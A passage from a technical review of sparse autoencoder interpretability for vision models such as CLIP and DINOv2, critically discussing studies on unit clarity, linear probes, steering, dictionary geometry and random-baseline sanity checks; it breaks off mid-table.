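The comparison with neurons is less informative than it looks, though. All the neurons had almost the same score. The best and worst scores both round to 0.01, and with CLIP as the judge they lie between 0.47 and 0.50. This is probably because an ordinary neuron is active to some degree on nearly every image, not because every neuron in the layer is equally unclear. Suppose that 1,000 images include 10 koalas, that the koalas have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, and that all other pairs have a similarity of 0. A unit that is active only on koalas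 scores 0.8. A neuron with an activation of 1 on the koalas and about 0.5 on everything else scores less than 0.001, even though its top ten images are the same. So the score depends on how rarely a unit is active as well as on how coherent it is, and SAE training is designed to make units rarely active.

With 64 times as many units as dimensions, the best unit in every layer scored 1.00, but a unit active on only two nearly identical photographs would also score 1.00. Scores were much lower in the middle of the network than near the end, which may partly be because the model used to judge similarity compares whole images. A unit for horizontal lines would be active on fences, shelves and horizons, and such a model would rate these images as dissimilar.

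Pach and colleagues also varied the number of active units and found that the SAEs with the clearest units reproduced the model's activations least accurately.

| Active units per image | Variance reconstructed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 61% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 67% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 75% | 0.07 |

### Categories and unfamiliar images

Some units correspond to categories broader than a single kind of object. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, looked for such units in a 40-layer DINOv2 model, with an SAE on the class token at every layer. ImageNet takes its 1,000 classes from WordNet, which arranges concepts in a tree. For each unit, they listed the classes on which it was active and found the smallest WordNet category containing them all. The unit's coverage is the share of that category's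 ImageNet classes on which it was active. A unit that is active on four of the five classes of sharks and rays, and on nothing else, has a coverage of 0.8. If it is also active on goldfish, the smallest category becomes "fish" and the coverage drops sharply, so a single stray class can give a good unit low coverage.

Across all layers, 593 of 491,520 units had a coverage above 0.75, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the 61,440 original dimensions. In layer 36, 90 units exactly covered a group of several classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. This result is more useful because a unit that responds to only one class automatically gets a coverage of 1. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the same team links the hierarchy to information that builds up in the class token from layer to layer.

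DINOv2 clearly represents some of these categories in a form that an SAE can pick out, but 90 units are less than 1% of the dictionary at that layer. Random directions are also a weak comparison unless they are active as rarely as SAE units, because a direction that responds to half of all classes cannot pick out one category, such as whales.

Pach and colleagues tried something similar with a Matryoshka SAE on photographs of plants and animals. They matched the sizes of its five nested groups of units to the number of categories at five levels of biological classification, from kingdoms to families. Units in later groups were more specific on average, but the increase was small and uneven.

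Olson and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on SAE coefficients instead of the original activations, and tested them on images that differ in style or difficulty from the ImageNet training set. The table gives the classifiers' accuracies in percent.

| Test images | DINOv2 | DINOv2 + SAE | CLIP | CLIP + SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 83.2 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| New photographs | 75.0 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
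| Pencil sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| Deliberately hard photographs | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 |

They describe this as better generalisation, but the results are mixed. Most of the gains are small, and DINOv2 lost almost nine points on art. A ResNet, a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet, lost accuracy on all five sets.

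An SAE might also help to detect unfamiliar images, since one trained on ImageNet should reconstruct other kinds of image less well. Olson and colleagues measured reconstruction errors on several collections of such images and found that the errors fell as more units became active, whatever the type or size of the SAE. They say that SAE features can be used for detection, but their main results do not include the share of unfamiliar images detected at a given false-alarm rate, which would establish this. Reconstructing unfamiliar images well makes an SAE a better general dictionary but worse at detecting those images.

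Olson and colleagues' other experiments provide less evidence about vision. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, they trained the SAE on the text encoder, so its units represent features of prompts rather than images. They also studied LLaVA, which feeds the output of a vision encoder into a language model. Many of the same units were active when LLaVA defined a clock and when it described a picture of one. But the activations in the second case came from LLaVA's written description, so both sets come from text about clocks. Olson and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

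### How many units an image needs

*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source toolkit with more than 80 pretrained SAEs for CLIP and for DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. Its SAEs for a CLIP model that divides an image into about 50 patches typically had more than 500 active units per patch. SAEs for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, have far fewer, between 12 and 74 per token.

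The table gives their values for each layer of CLIP's residual stream. The numbers of active units are from ReLU SAEs trained on all tokens. The losses are from separate SAEs trained only on the class token, with 64 active units. These losses measure how well CLIP classified ImageNet images when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. Lower is better, and CLIP's loss with the original activations was 6.7622.

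| Layer | Active units, average token | Active units, class token | Loss with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,111 | 40 | 6.7622 |
| 1 | 1,508 | 27 | 6.7622 |
| 2 | 718 | 10 | 6.7622 |
| 3 | 2,054 | 78 | 6.7622 |
| 4 | 2,068 | 157 | 6.7622 |
| 5 | 1,954 | 229 | 6.7622 |
| 6 | 1,718 | 321 | 6.7622 |
| 7 | 1,688 | 494 | 6.7621 |
| 8 | 1,571 | 791 | 6.7620 |
| 9 | 1,534 | 1,053 | 6.7616 |
| 10 | 1,293 | 1,010 | 6.7604 |
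| 11 | 1,405 | 1,189 | 6.7578 |

Joseph and colleagues suggest four reasons for the high numbers:

- Images may simply hold more information at each position than text does.
- Patches are large. GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens, about 20 times the number of patches here, and 500 divided by 20 is 25, which is normal for text.
- The class token has to describe the whole image, so it needs more and more units as it collects information in later layers.
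- Researchers developed the training methods for text, and these may suit images badly.

The patch calculation is rough, because 1,024 tokens is the longest text GPT-2 accepts, not the number of text tokens equivalent to an image. But it suggests a testable prediction that a ViT with smaller patches should need fewer units per patch.

Another reason is that most of these SAEs were trained with a very weak penalty for using many units. Most reconstructed about 98% of the variance. When Joseph and colleagues used a much stronger penalty for an SAE on layer 10 patches, it had only 89 active units per patch. It reconstructed 72% of the variance, but CLIP's loss barely changed. However, they also report that SAEs limited to 64 or 128 active units still had polysemantic units.

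A dictionary that needs 2,000 active units at once is not a sparse description in the sense of the linear representation hypothesis, even if its individual units look clear. CLIP's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so any 768 linearly independent directions can already reproduce it perfectly.

Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction normally makes the model worse, because some information is lost, but in the table CLIP's loss fell slightly in the later layers. DINO's loss fell at five of the twelve layers, by at most 0.016 from about 1.885, and rose at the other seven. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE removes noise.

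CLIP's losses are hard to interpret because they are close to 6.908, the loss from guessing at random among 1,000 classes, although CLIP classifies images far better than chance. The calculation probably used CLIP's raw similarities between images and class names, without the large multiplier that CLIP normally applies to them. Pach and colleagues report average similarities of 0.283 for matching pairs and 0.185 for random ones, which would give a loss of about 6.81 without the multiplier. A slightly lower loss calculated this way does not necessarily mean more correct answers.

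Both studies trained their SAEs on ImageNet images and tested them on ImageNet classes, which could explain both the lower loss and the small gains in accuracy that Olson and colleagues found. SAEs trained this way would preserve the differences that matter among ImageNet images. If this explanation is right, the benefit should shrink or reverse on other kinds of images, as it did when DINOv2 classified art.

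### One dictionary for several vision models

If vision models learn the same features, a single dictionary might serve several of them. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 6,144 units on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised ViT. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share one list of coefficients. Each training step picks a model i at random, encodes its activations Aᵢ, and uses the result to rebuild the activations of all three models:

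L = Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − Encodeᵢ(Aᵢ)Dⱼ‖

Under this loss, a unit is most useful if its activity in one model helps to predict the activations of the others.

Each model's activations predicted part of the variance in the others on images kept out of training. More than 1,000 units were active about equally often in all three models. Units can be active equally often but on different patches, so Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often a unit active in one model was active in all three. This happened 50–80% of the time for the 100 or so most important units. Overall, it happened 27% of the time for DINOv2, 33% for the supervised ViT and 34% for SigLIP.

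They conclude that the most important features are also the most universal, because units that were often active in all three models contributed more to the reconstruction (correlation of 0.63). Part of this correlation follows from how the two quantities are defined, since both increase with how often a unit is active.

Thasarathan and colleagues then trained an ordinary SAE on each model and looked for the shared units in it. They found a reasonably close match for 38% of the shared units in the supervised ViT, 26% in DINOv2 and 23% in SigLIP. They suggest that the rest may be real features that ordinary SAEs miss, but these units may instead be products of a loss that rewards sharing. Two ordinary SAEs trained on the same model can also differ substantially, so the low overlap doesn't show which explanation is right.

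Some units are active only in DINOv2, even though the shared loss discourages this. Several respond to perspective, such as lines that converge towards a vanishing point or scenes viewed at an angle, and others respond to the corners of box-shaped objects. DINOv2 learned by matching different crops and views of the same image, which might explain its sensitivity to geometry.

### Reading images with a text dictionary

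Labelling visual units is slow, while many text SAEs already have labels for their units. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore used text SAEs to read image tokens. Their method, VISTA, uses a model built like LLaVA, in which a projector converts each patch token into a vector that the language model can process alongside words. VISTA leaves the vision encoder, the language model and the text SAE unchanged, and trains only the projector. The loss is

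L = L_answer + the average over chosen layers of ‖SAE(v) − v‖²

where v is the activation of an image token inside the language model. L_answer is lower when the language model gives the right text for an image. The other term is lower when the text SAE can rebuild the image tokens, and Kravets and colleagues applied it to the first five layers.

For each image and layer, another AI model judged whether at least one of the labels of the three most active units described something visible in the image. The measure of success, called the matching rate, was how often one did. With DINOv2 and the language model Gemma-2-2B, the extra term roughly tripled this rate. With the term added, Gemma-2-2B generally became slightly worse at answering questions about images, while LLaMA-3.1-8B improved on most tests.

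VISTA also showed how well vision encoders preserve location. With Gemma-2-2B, the patch that most strongly activated an object's unit lay within that object's bounding box 93% of the time for DINOv2 but 20% for CLIP. A CLIP patch that shows only background may activate the "cat" unit because there is a cat elsewhere in the picture.

The success of VISTA's projector shows that the vision encoder holds the relevant information in a form that a linear map can use, but not that vision and language models have the same features. Suppose a vision encoder stores cats along direction u and dogs along direction v, while a language model stores them along p and q. As long as u and v are not parallel, some linear map sends u to p and v to q, whatever p and q are. The same holds for as many independent directions as the encoder has dimensions. A projector trained to fit the text dictionary can therefore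 succeed even if the two models arrange their concepts quite differently.

Kravets and colleagues also trained projectors without the extra term, which is a better test of what the models share. In the Gemma models, image tokens activated many text units at once and the SAE reconstructed them poorly until the last layers, where they came to resemble text tokens. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, image tokens never came to resemble text tokens, and the matching rate stayed low throughout. Attempts to edit image tokens along text directions also mostly failed without the extra term. The late match in Gemma was partly due to the projector, which had learned to produce tokens that the language model could describe.

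### What an interpretable unit can show

If a unit's top images share an obvious property, a linear projection and a threshold can pick out at least the clearest examples of that property from the model's activations. This is a substantial finding for a unit like "Brazil", because a flag, a pavement and a city look so different. It is weaker for a koala unit, because photographs of koalas have similar colours and shapes. Even an untrained network would give them somewhat similar activations, and an SAE could learn a unit from that similarity alone.

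Top images also provide little evidence about the unit's weaker activations, which may be far more numerous, and none about whether the network uses the property.

Clear SAE units are also not evidence of superposition. Pach and colleagues got much of their improvement from an SAE with as many units as the layer has dimensions, so the features may just be rotated relative to the neurons.

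## Geometric tests of whether visual concepts are linear directions

An SAE describes every activation as a sum of directions, so finding clear units in its dictionary does not test whether the network stores concepts as directions. Researchers also use "linear" for different claims: that a simple classifier can read a concept off the activations, that the network itself depends on the direction the classifier found, or that the whole activation is a sparse sum of such directions, as the linear representation hypothesis states.

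One of these claims can be true when another is false. A concept can be readable from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it, as Zhao warns about probes. A ViT could also use a direction for "dog" even if the rest of the activation did not break down into a few concepts.

### Reading depth from image features

A linear probe is a classifier that computes only weighted sums of the activations. In *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) used probes to estimate the distance from the camera to each part of an indoor scene. They compared three large ViTs that learned without labels: DINOv2; a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by reconstructing the pixels of hidden patches; and iBOT, which combines the approaches of the other two.

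For each model, they trained three depth estimators: a linear probe, a small nonlinear network that processes one patch at a time, and a larger decoder that combines information from all patches. The table gives the percentage of pixels whose estimated depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

| Model | Linear probe | Nonlinear, one patch | Decoder, all patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 91.6 | 93.3 | 94.8 |
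| iBOT | 82.0 | 83.8 | 85.2 |
| MAE | 60.3 | 63.9 | 70.2 |

A linear probe can read almost all the depth information in DINOv2, since the decoder adds only three points. It adds ten in the MAE, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MAE spreads its depth information over many patches. This spreading explains only a small part of the difference between the models. DINOv2 leads the MAE by 31 points with the linear probe and by 25 with the decoder, so the MAE may hold less information about depth.

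They also measured how many directions the linear probe needed. They used singular value decomposition to rank directions by how strongly the probe's weights relied on them, then projected the activations onto the top k directions and passed the result to the unchanged probe. The MAE reached 98% of its full linear score with 32 directions, while DINOv2 needed at least 64. These subspaces are small compared with the 4,096 activation dimensions, taken from four layers, but much larger than a single direction. For DINOv2, the top 16 directions were nearly the same when they trained the probe from three different starting points.

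The controls were random subspaces of the same size and the part of the activations left over after the projection. Accuracy fell below 18% for both, but the method almost guarantees this result. A random 64-dimensional subspace keeps on average 64/4,096, or 1.6%, of an activation's squared length, and the leftover part lacks the directions the probe relies on. Training a new probe on the leftover part would have been a better test of whether the network also stored depth elsewhere. The experiment shows which directions one probe relies on, but it doesn't establish whether DINOv2 uses them.

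The choice of layer also matters, because a concept that looks nonlinear in the last layer may have been easy to read a few layers earlier. In DINOv2, which has 24 layers, surface orientation was most readable at layer 18, depth at layer 21 and object categories at layer 24.

### Steering what a model describes

Testing whether a model uses a direction requires an intervention. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, carried one out on LLaVA-NeXT, a later version of LLaVA that combines CLIP with a language model of 7 billion parameters. A linear probe on the average image token identified ImageNet classes about as well as probes on standard image encoders. They then picked 50 random pairs of classes and computed a steering vector for each:

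v = (average activation for the target class) − (average activation for the original class)

The researchers added multiples of the vector v to every image token and asked the model questions about the image. When the image showed hay bales on a farm and the target was "pizza", the model described a picnic. It described a live chicken as a roast chicken and, under stronger steering, as a pizza. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades correlated strongly with people's judgements.

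Steering vectors computed from class names worked no better than random vectors, and much worse than vectors computed from images. This shows that the effect depends on the direction and not just on disturbing the activations. It also suggests that the model does not represent a picture of a pizza and the word "pizza" along the same direction, at least where steering works. Kravets and colleagues also had little success editing image tokens along text directions in models without their extra training.

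Steering had less effect in later layers. When Rajaram and colleagues set all image tokens to zero after layer 12, the model's descriptions stayed coherent, so by then the model had probably moved the necessary information into the text tokens. However, a coherent description can still be wrong.

These results are good evidence that a transformer can use image classes as directions. But the directions are in the language model, which received further training on images, so the results don't show that CLIP's image encoder or DINOv2 uses such directions. Reproducing most of a steering vector's effect took about 20 SAE atoms, although two would have been enough if each class had its own atom.

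### What the DINOv2 dictionary contains

Fel and colleagues tested the claim about whole activations using a dictionary of 32,000 atoms for DINOv2. The dictionary represents each token with 8 atoms and reconstructs more than 88% of the variance. To make the dictionary more reproducible, they required each atom to be an average of real activations.

They trained linear probes on DINOv2 for three tasks and worked out how much each atom contributed. If an activation a is approximately zD, a probe with weights W gives

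aWᵀ ≈ z(DWᵀ)

so an atom's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by its overlap with the probe's weights. Classification drew on a large, scattered set of atoms. For segmentation, which assigns each part of an image to a category, all of the 50 most important atoms responded to the borders of objects. The atoms for depth fell into clusters that responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture. Hundreds of other atoms were active only on the register tokens and responded to properties of the whole scene, such as lighting or motion blur.

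Some properties of the dictionary fit the linear representation hypothesis. Most pairs of atoms are nearly orthogonal, and each atom is spread over many coordinates rather than aligned with one. The spread is weak evidence of superposition, since rotating the features would also produce it.

The dictionary also contains pairs of atoms that point in nearly opposite directions, such as those for vertical and horizontal lines, or white and black shirts. Coefficients in this dictionary cannot be negative, so an axis with two meaningful ends needs an atom for each. These pairs are compatible with storing concepts as linear directions, and the toy models of Elhage and colleagues produced similar ones. However, two concepts with a cosine similarity near −1 can therefore be closely related.

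Three atoms fit the hypothesis less well. They are weakly active across the whole dataset and indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Fel and colleagues describe the result as a mixture of a few dense features and many sparse ones.

### Atoms that are active everywhere except on the object

For rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important atoms for classification was active across most of the image but not on the animal. It became inactive when the animal was absent, so it was not a background detector. Fel and colleagues masked random parts of each image, using 8,000 masks per explanation, and found that the animal's pixels had the largest effect on the atom. They call these atoms "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as a form of negation, meaning that the object exists but this patch is not part of it.

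The finding shows that heatmaps, which researchers often use to label units, can mislead. A heatmap of an Elsewhere atom would suggest that the classifier relies on grass or sky, when the evidence comes from the rabbit.

It is less certain that the atom represents negation. Fel and colleagues mention another interpretation, that the network spreads evidence about the object over the surrounding patches, which would be useful because the classifier averages over patches. The SAE could then create the gap at the animal. Suppose that every patch carries a general "rabbit in this image" signal, and that patches on the rabbit also carry strong signals for ears, fur and eyes. Because the SAE keeps only about eight atoms per token, the specific atoms could displace the general one on those patches. Checking the general atom's score before the SAE discards the weaker atoms would help distinguish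 the two explanations.

### How close to orthogonal 32,000 directions can be

The linear representation hypothesis does not specify how small ε, the largest allowed overlap between atoms, has to be. But the size of the dictionary sets a lower limit on ε, known as the Welch bound.

Take c vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, and let G = DDᵀ be the table of their overlaps. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to c. At most d eigenvalues are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least c²/d. The squares of all entries in G have the same sum. Subtracting the c diagonal entries and dividing by the remaining c(c − 1) shows that the average squared overlap is at least (c − d)/(d(c − 1)). The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the square root of this average:

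max |Dᵢ · Dⱼ| ≥ √((c − d) / (d(c − 1)))

For 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, this gives √(31,232 / (768 × 31,999)) ≈ 0.036.

The bound does not guarantee that such an arrangement exists. Fel and colleagues searched for the best arrangement for six hours on a GPU and got the largest overlap down to 0.066. For random directions, the largest of the 512 million overlaps should be about 0.21.

| Set of 32,000 directions | Largest overlap | Smallest angle between two lines |
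|---|---|---|
| Welch bound | 0.036 | 88° |
| Best arrangement found | 0.066 | 86° |
| Random directions (estimate) | about 0.21 | about 78° |
| DINOv2 dictionary | close to 1 | close to 0° |

The last row reflects the opposite pairs, which lie almost on the same line. Treating each pair as a single axis would remove this part of the problem. But the dictionary also has more large overlaps than random directions do, and its atoms are concentrated in some parts of the space. Training started from random atoms and made them less orthogonal. The 100 most important atoms for each task were more similar to one another than randomly chosen atoms.

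This dictionary therefore does not strictly meet the definition of nearly orthogonal. But the hypothesis only requires that some suitable dictionary exists, and an SAE may not find it. Fel and colleagues point out that training on squared error assigns more atoms to directions in which the activations vary a lot. Requiring atoms to be averages of real activations could also make them more alike, because they would share whatever the activations have in common.

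In the toy models, features that are often active together should avoid overlapping. In DINOv2, atoms that were often active together overlapped slightly more than others (correlation of 0.28). But Fel and colleagues note that the algebra of reconstruction may produce a positive relationship, so the result is weak evidence against the toy models.

### Smooth patterns within an image

Fel and colleagues then analyzed DINOv2's patch tokens without the dictionary, one image at a time, using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. A few directions captured much of the variation. The tokens changed smoothly across the image, and the transitions often followed the outlines of objects.

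Position could have caused the smooth pattern, because a ViT receives information about where each patch is. A linear classifier could recover a patch's exact location up to layer 8. By the last layers, the position information had shrunk to about two dimensions, which is enough for a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. The smooth pattern remained after the position directions were removed, so these directions do not explain it.

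The pattern is weaker evidence against a sparse sum, because two neighbouring patches of a rabbit's fur look alike and almost any useful code would give them similar vectors. Sparse coding can also explain why a few directions capture so much of the variation. If only 20 atoms are active anywhere in an image, its tokens span at most 20 dimensions.

### Joint embeddings of images and text

A model such as CLIP places images and captions in one space, so a concept such as "surfboard" could have a single direction that is active for both. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on 600,000 embeddings from each of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. Almost all of the weight went to units that were active only for images or only for captions. Yet many of the units' directions were poor at telling images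 from captions.

The SAE's cutoff can make a unit active only on images even when its direction is a poor way to separate images from captions. Suppose a unit becomes active at a score of 0.30, photographs of surfboards score 0.32, and captions about surfboards score 0.28. The unit will be active only on the photographs, although the two scores barely differ. The direction will also be almost useless for separating images from captions in general, because most of them have nothing to do with surfboards and score near zero. So whether a concept looks specific to images can depend on the SAE as well as on the model.

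To find the links between the two kinds of unit, Papadimitriou and colleagues defined a bridge score for image unit i and caption unit j:

Bᵢⱼ = (average of zᵢ × zⱼ over matching pairs) × (Dᵢ · Dⱼ)

A pair of units gets a high score when both are active on matching images and captions and their atoms point in similar directions. The scores for all pairs add up to the average similarity between the reconstructed embeddings of matching images and captions, so each score is one pair's contribution to that similarity. One unit for pictures of surfboards was linked to a group of caption units. Two units that are active on almost everything could also get a high score, so a comparison with mismatched images and captions would help.

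In the SAEs for SigLIP2, the most heavily weighted directions were much more reliable than the rest. Across five training runs, matched directions had an average similarity of only 0.16. The average was 0.92 for the 512 directions with the largest average coefficients, which carried about 99% of the total weight. SigLIP2's embeddings have at least 768 dimensions, so these 512 directions do not require superposition. The unstable directions included some for coherent but rare concepts, such as yaks. According to the toy models, rare concepts are the ones that should share dimensions, so the SAEs give the least reliable evidence about the concepts most likely to be in superposition.

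### Features that need more than one dimension

Language models contain well-studied exceptions to the idea that each concept has one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. If Monday is day 0, the position of day n is roughly

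(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

A single coordinate is not enough to identify the day, because days such as Tuesday (n = 1) and Sunday (n = 6) have the same first coordinate. With both coordinates, adding days becomes a rotation. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the models use these circles to answer questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?"

A group of directions counts as a feature of this kind only if it is irreducible, which Engels and colleagues define as having no rotation or shift that splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. If latitude and longitude are independent, they count as two features. On a circle, knowing one coordinate narrows down the other however the axes are rotated, so the two coordinates form a single feature.

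The circles contradict the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but not the claim that an activation is a sparse sum of features. Engels and colleagues still describe activations as sparse sums, but they allow each feature to occupy a small subspace instead of a line, provided the subspaces are nearly orthogonal to one another.

This revision could explain some of the overlapping atoms in DINOv2. An SAE tends to cover a circle with many atoms that point in slightly different directions, so one feature appears as a cluster of similar atoms. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping similar atoms and then examining each group. In DINOv2, the 500 most important atoms for segmentation form an arc when plotted in two dimensions, while 500 random atoms show no structure. Border orientation could plausibly be a circular feature, and so could the angle of a curve, since the curve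 detectors in the convolutional network InceptionV1 together cover the full circle. Establishing that the arc reflects a circular feature would also require testing whether the feature is irreducible, and then whether moving along the arc changes the model's output as predicted.

A concept manifold is a curved set of activations that represents one concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) is about how SAEs handle them.

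### Concepts as regions instead of directions

Fel and colleagues propose a larger revision, the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It starts from how attention works. For a given token, head h assigns a weight αₕⱼ to each available value vector vₕⱼ. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the head's output is a weighted average. With three value vectors, the output lies inside the triangle that they form. With more, it lies inside their convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Each head's output then passes through a matrix Wₕ, and the layer adds the results:

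y = the sum over heads h of Wₕ(αₕ₁vₕ₁ + αₕ₂vₕ₂ + …)

The Minkowski sum of two shapes contains every sum of a point in one and a point in the other. If one head can produce any point on a horizontal segment of length 2 and another can produce any point on a vertical segment of length 1, the sum of their outputs can be any point in a 2 × 1 rectangle.

The hypothesis extends this picture to the whole activation. It proposes that a layer has a large set of reference points, called archetypes, divided into groups. Each token's activation is the sum of weighted averages of the archetypes in a few of these groups. For example, a patch might be mostly "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colours and "fluffy" among the textures. A concept is an archetype or the region around it. Moving an activation towards "rabbit" should strengthen the concept until the activation reaches the archetype,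 and moving it further should take it outside the range of normal activations.

The derivation does not fully establish the hypothesis. A head's value vectors are computed from the tokens of the current image, so they form a different shape for every image, whereas the hypothesis requires archetypes that stay the same. The residual stream also contains the outputs of earlier layers and of MLPs, which are not weighted averages. Finally, any finite set of activations fits inside some convex hull, so the hypothesis is informative only if a limited set of shared archetypes can describe the activations and each token uses few groups.

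Fel and colleagues offer three observations in support, which they describe as preliminary.

The first concerns paths between tokens. Straight lines between two tokens quickly moved away from real activations. Paths made of short steps between similar tokens stayed close, but they had to, because they pass through real tokens. The straight-line result counts against the strict version of the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex shapes is convex and so contains the straight line between any two of its points. It fits better with a looser version in which different tokens use different groups. It also fits a sparse code, because the midpoint between two tokens with 8 active atoms each can have 16 active atoms.

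They also reconstructed tokens as weighted averages of archetypes. With about ten archetypes per image, the error was as low as the SAE's, but the archetypes could differ between images, while the SAE used one dictionary for all images. Ten points span at most nine dimensions, so PCA fitted to each image with nine components would have a squared error at least as low. The result mostly confirms that the tokens of one image vary in few dimensions.

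Finally, the archetypes formed groups that tended to be active together, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the groups appeared after clustering, which can make such groups visible in many kinds of data. Repeating the analysis on shuffled coefficients would show how much of the pattern to expect by chance.

A stronger test would fit grouped archetypes on one set of images, use them to reconstruct activations from another set, and compare the results with those of an SAE with the same number of stored vectors and active coefficients. If the archetypes did consistently worse, the hypothesis would be much less appealing. Activations alone cannot show which groups the network uses, because different groups can produce the same shape. The 2 × 1 rectangle could also come from three heads, two with horizontal segments of length 1 and one with a vertical segment. Researchers would therefore have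 to record the outputs of individual heads. Fel and colleagues predict that the groups correspond to heads and that the heads' subspaces add together. If the groups cut across heads instead, attention would not explain them.

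## Controls: random baselines, labelled concepts and repeated training

Much of the evidence that SAEs find concepts in vision models consists of accurate reconstructions and coherent example images. An SAE can produce both without finding the concepts the network stores.

Accurate reconstruction is weak evidence because very different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations. Example images are also weak evidence, since the network already places similar images close together and even a random direction can therefore look like a concept. For any random direction in CLIP's activation space, one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes will by chance lie further along it than the others. If the images in that class are close together, most of the 16 ImageNet images furthest along the direction will come from it.

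Different controls rule out different explanations of this kind.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Train the SAE on a network with random weights | The concepts come from the images or the method, not from what the network learned |
| Give the SAE itself random weights | Arbitrary directions would score just as well |
| Compare units with labels that people made beforehand | The researcher sees a pattern in a few chosen images |
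| Change one property of an image | The unit responds to something that usually accompanies the property |
| Train the SAE again from a different starting point | The unit is an accident of one training run |

### Random dictionaries in language models

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features, made each activation from about 20 of them, and trained four types of SAE with 3,200 units each. When all features were equally common, three of the types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them.

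When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other types 7–9%, nearly all of them common. This test is harder than most real cases, since it has one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with one for every 96 in the DINOv2 dictionary with 32,000 atoms. But it shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the features.

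They then trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at random values. In one version, the decoder, which contains the atoms, stayed random. In another, each atom could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. In a third, the encoder's directions stayed random, so training could adjust when a unit became active but not what it responded to. The table gives results for BatchTopK. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single unit, where guessing gives 0.5. Fact editing measures whether changing the units alters one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

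| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Atoms kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on an automated test of how well a language model could describe its units, and the SAE whose atoms stayed near their random start scored 0.88. However, those atoms are far from random. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn. With a random encoder, only about 30% of units scored above 0.7 on the same test.

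Full training was significantly better in 41 of the 60 concept detection and fact editing comparisons. So training helps, but surprisingly little if these scores measure whether an SAE has found real features.

Korznikov and colleagues also informally checked CLIP, using pretrained SAEs from the Prisma toolkit. They compared images for rarely active units with those for units in SAEs with random weights. Some trained units in layers 3 and 9 were clearer, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They gave no scores, so the check is only weak evidence that the problem extends to vision.

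### Matching units to labelled attributes

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran a more thorough test on vision models, using two datasets that people had already labelled. CUB contains photographs of birds labelled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and belly pattern, and COCO contains everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. The researchers trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 units, on the class tokens of CLIP and a small DINOv2 model.

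To compare a unit with an attribute, they recorded only whether the unit was active on each image. Precision (P) is the share of the images activating the unit that have the attribute. Recall (R) is the share of the images with the attribute that activate the unit. A single score combines them:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally. With β = 0.5, precision counts more.

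One attribute may be split over several units, so Klotz and colleagues match each attribute to a small group of units, which counts as active if any of its members is. They build the group greedily:

1. Choose the unit with the highest F₀.₅ for the images that have the attribute and that the group does not yet cover.
2. Mark the images on which this unit is active as covered.
3. Repeat until another unit would no longer raise the F₁ of the whole group, or until the group has three units.

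Suppose there are twelve photographs of birds, and the birds in photographs 1–6 have striped bellies. The SAE has three units.

| Unit | Active on photographs | F₁ | F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (small brown birds) | 1–5, 7–9 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
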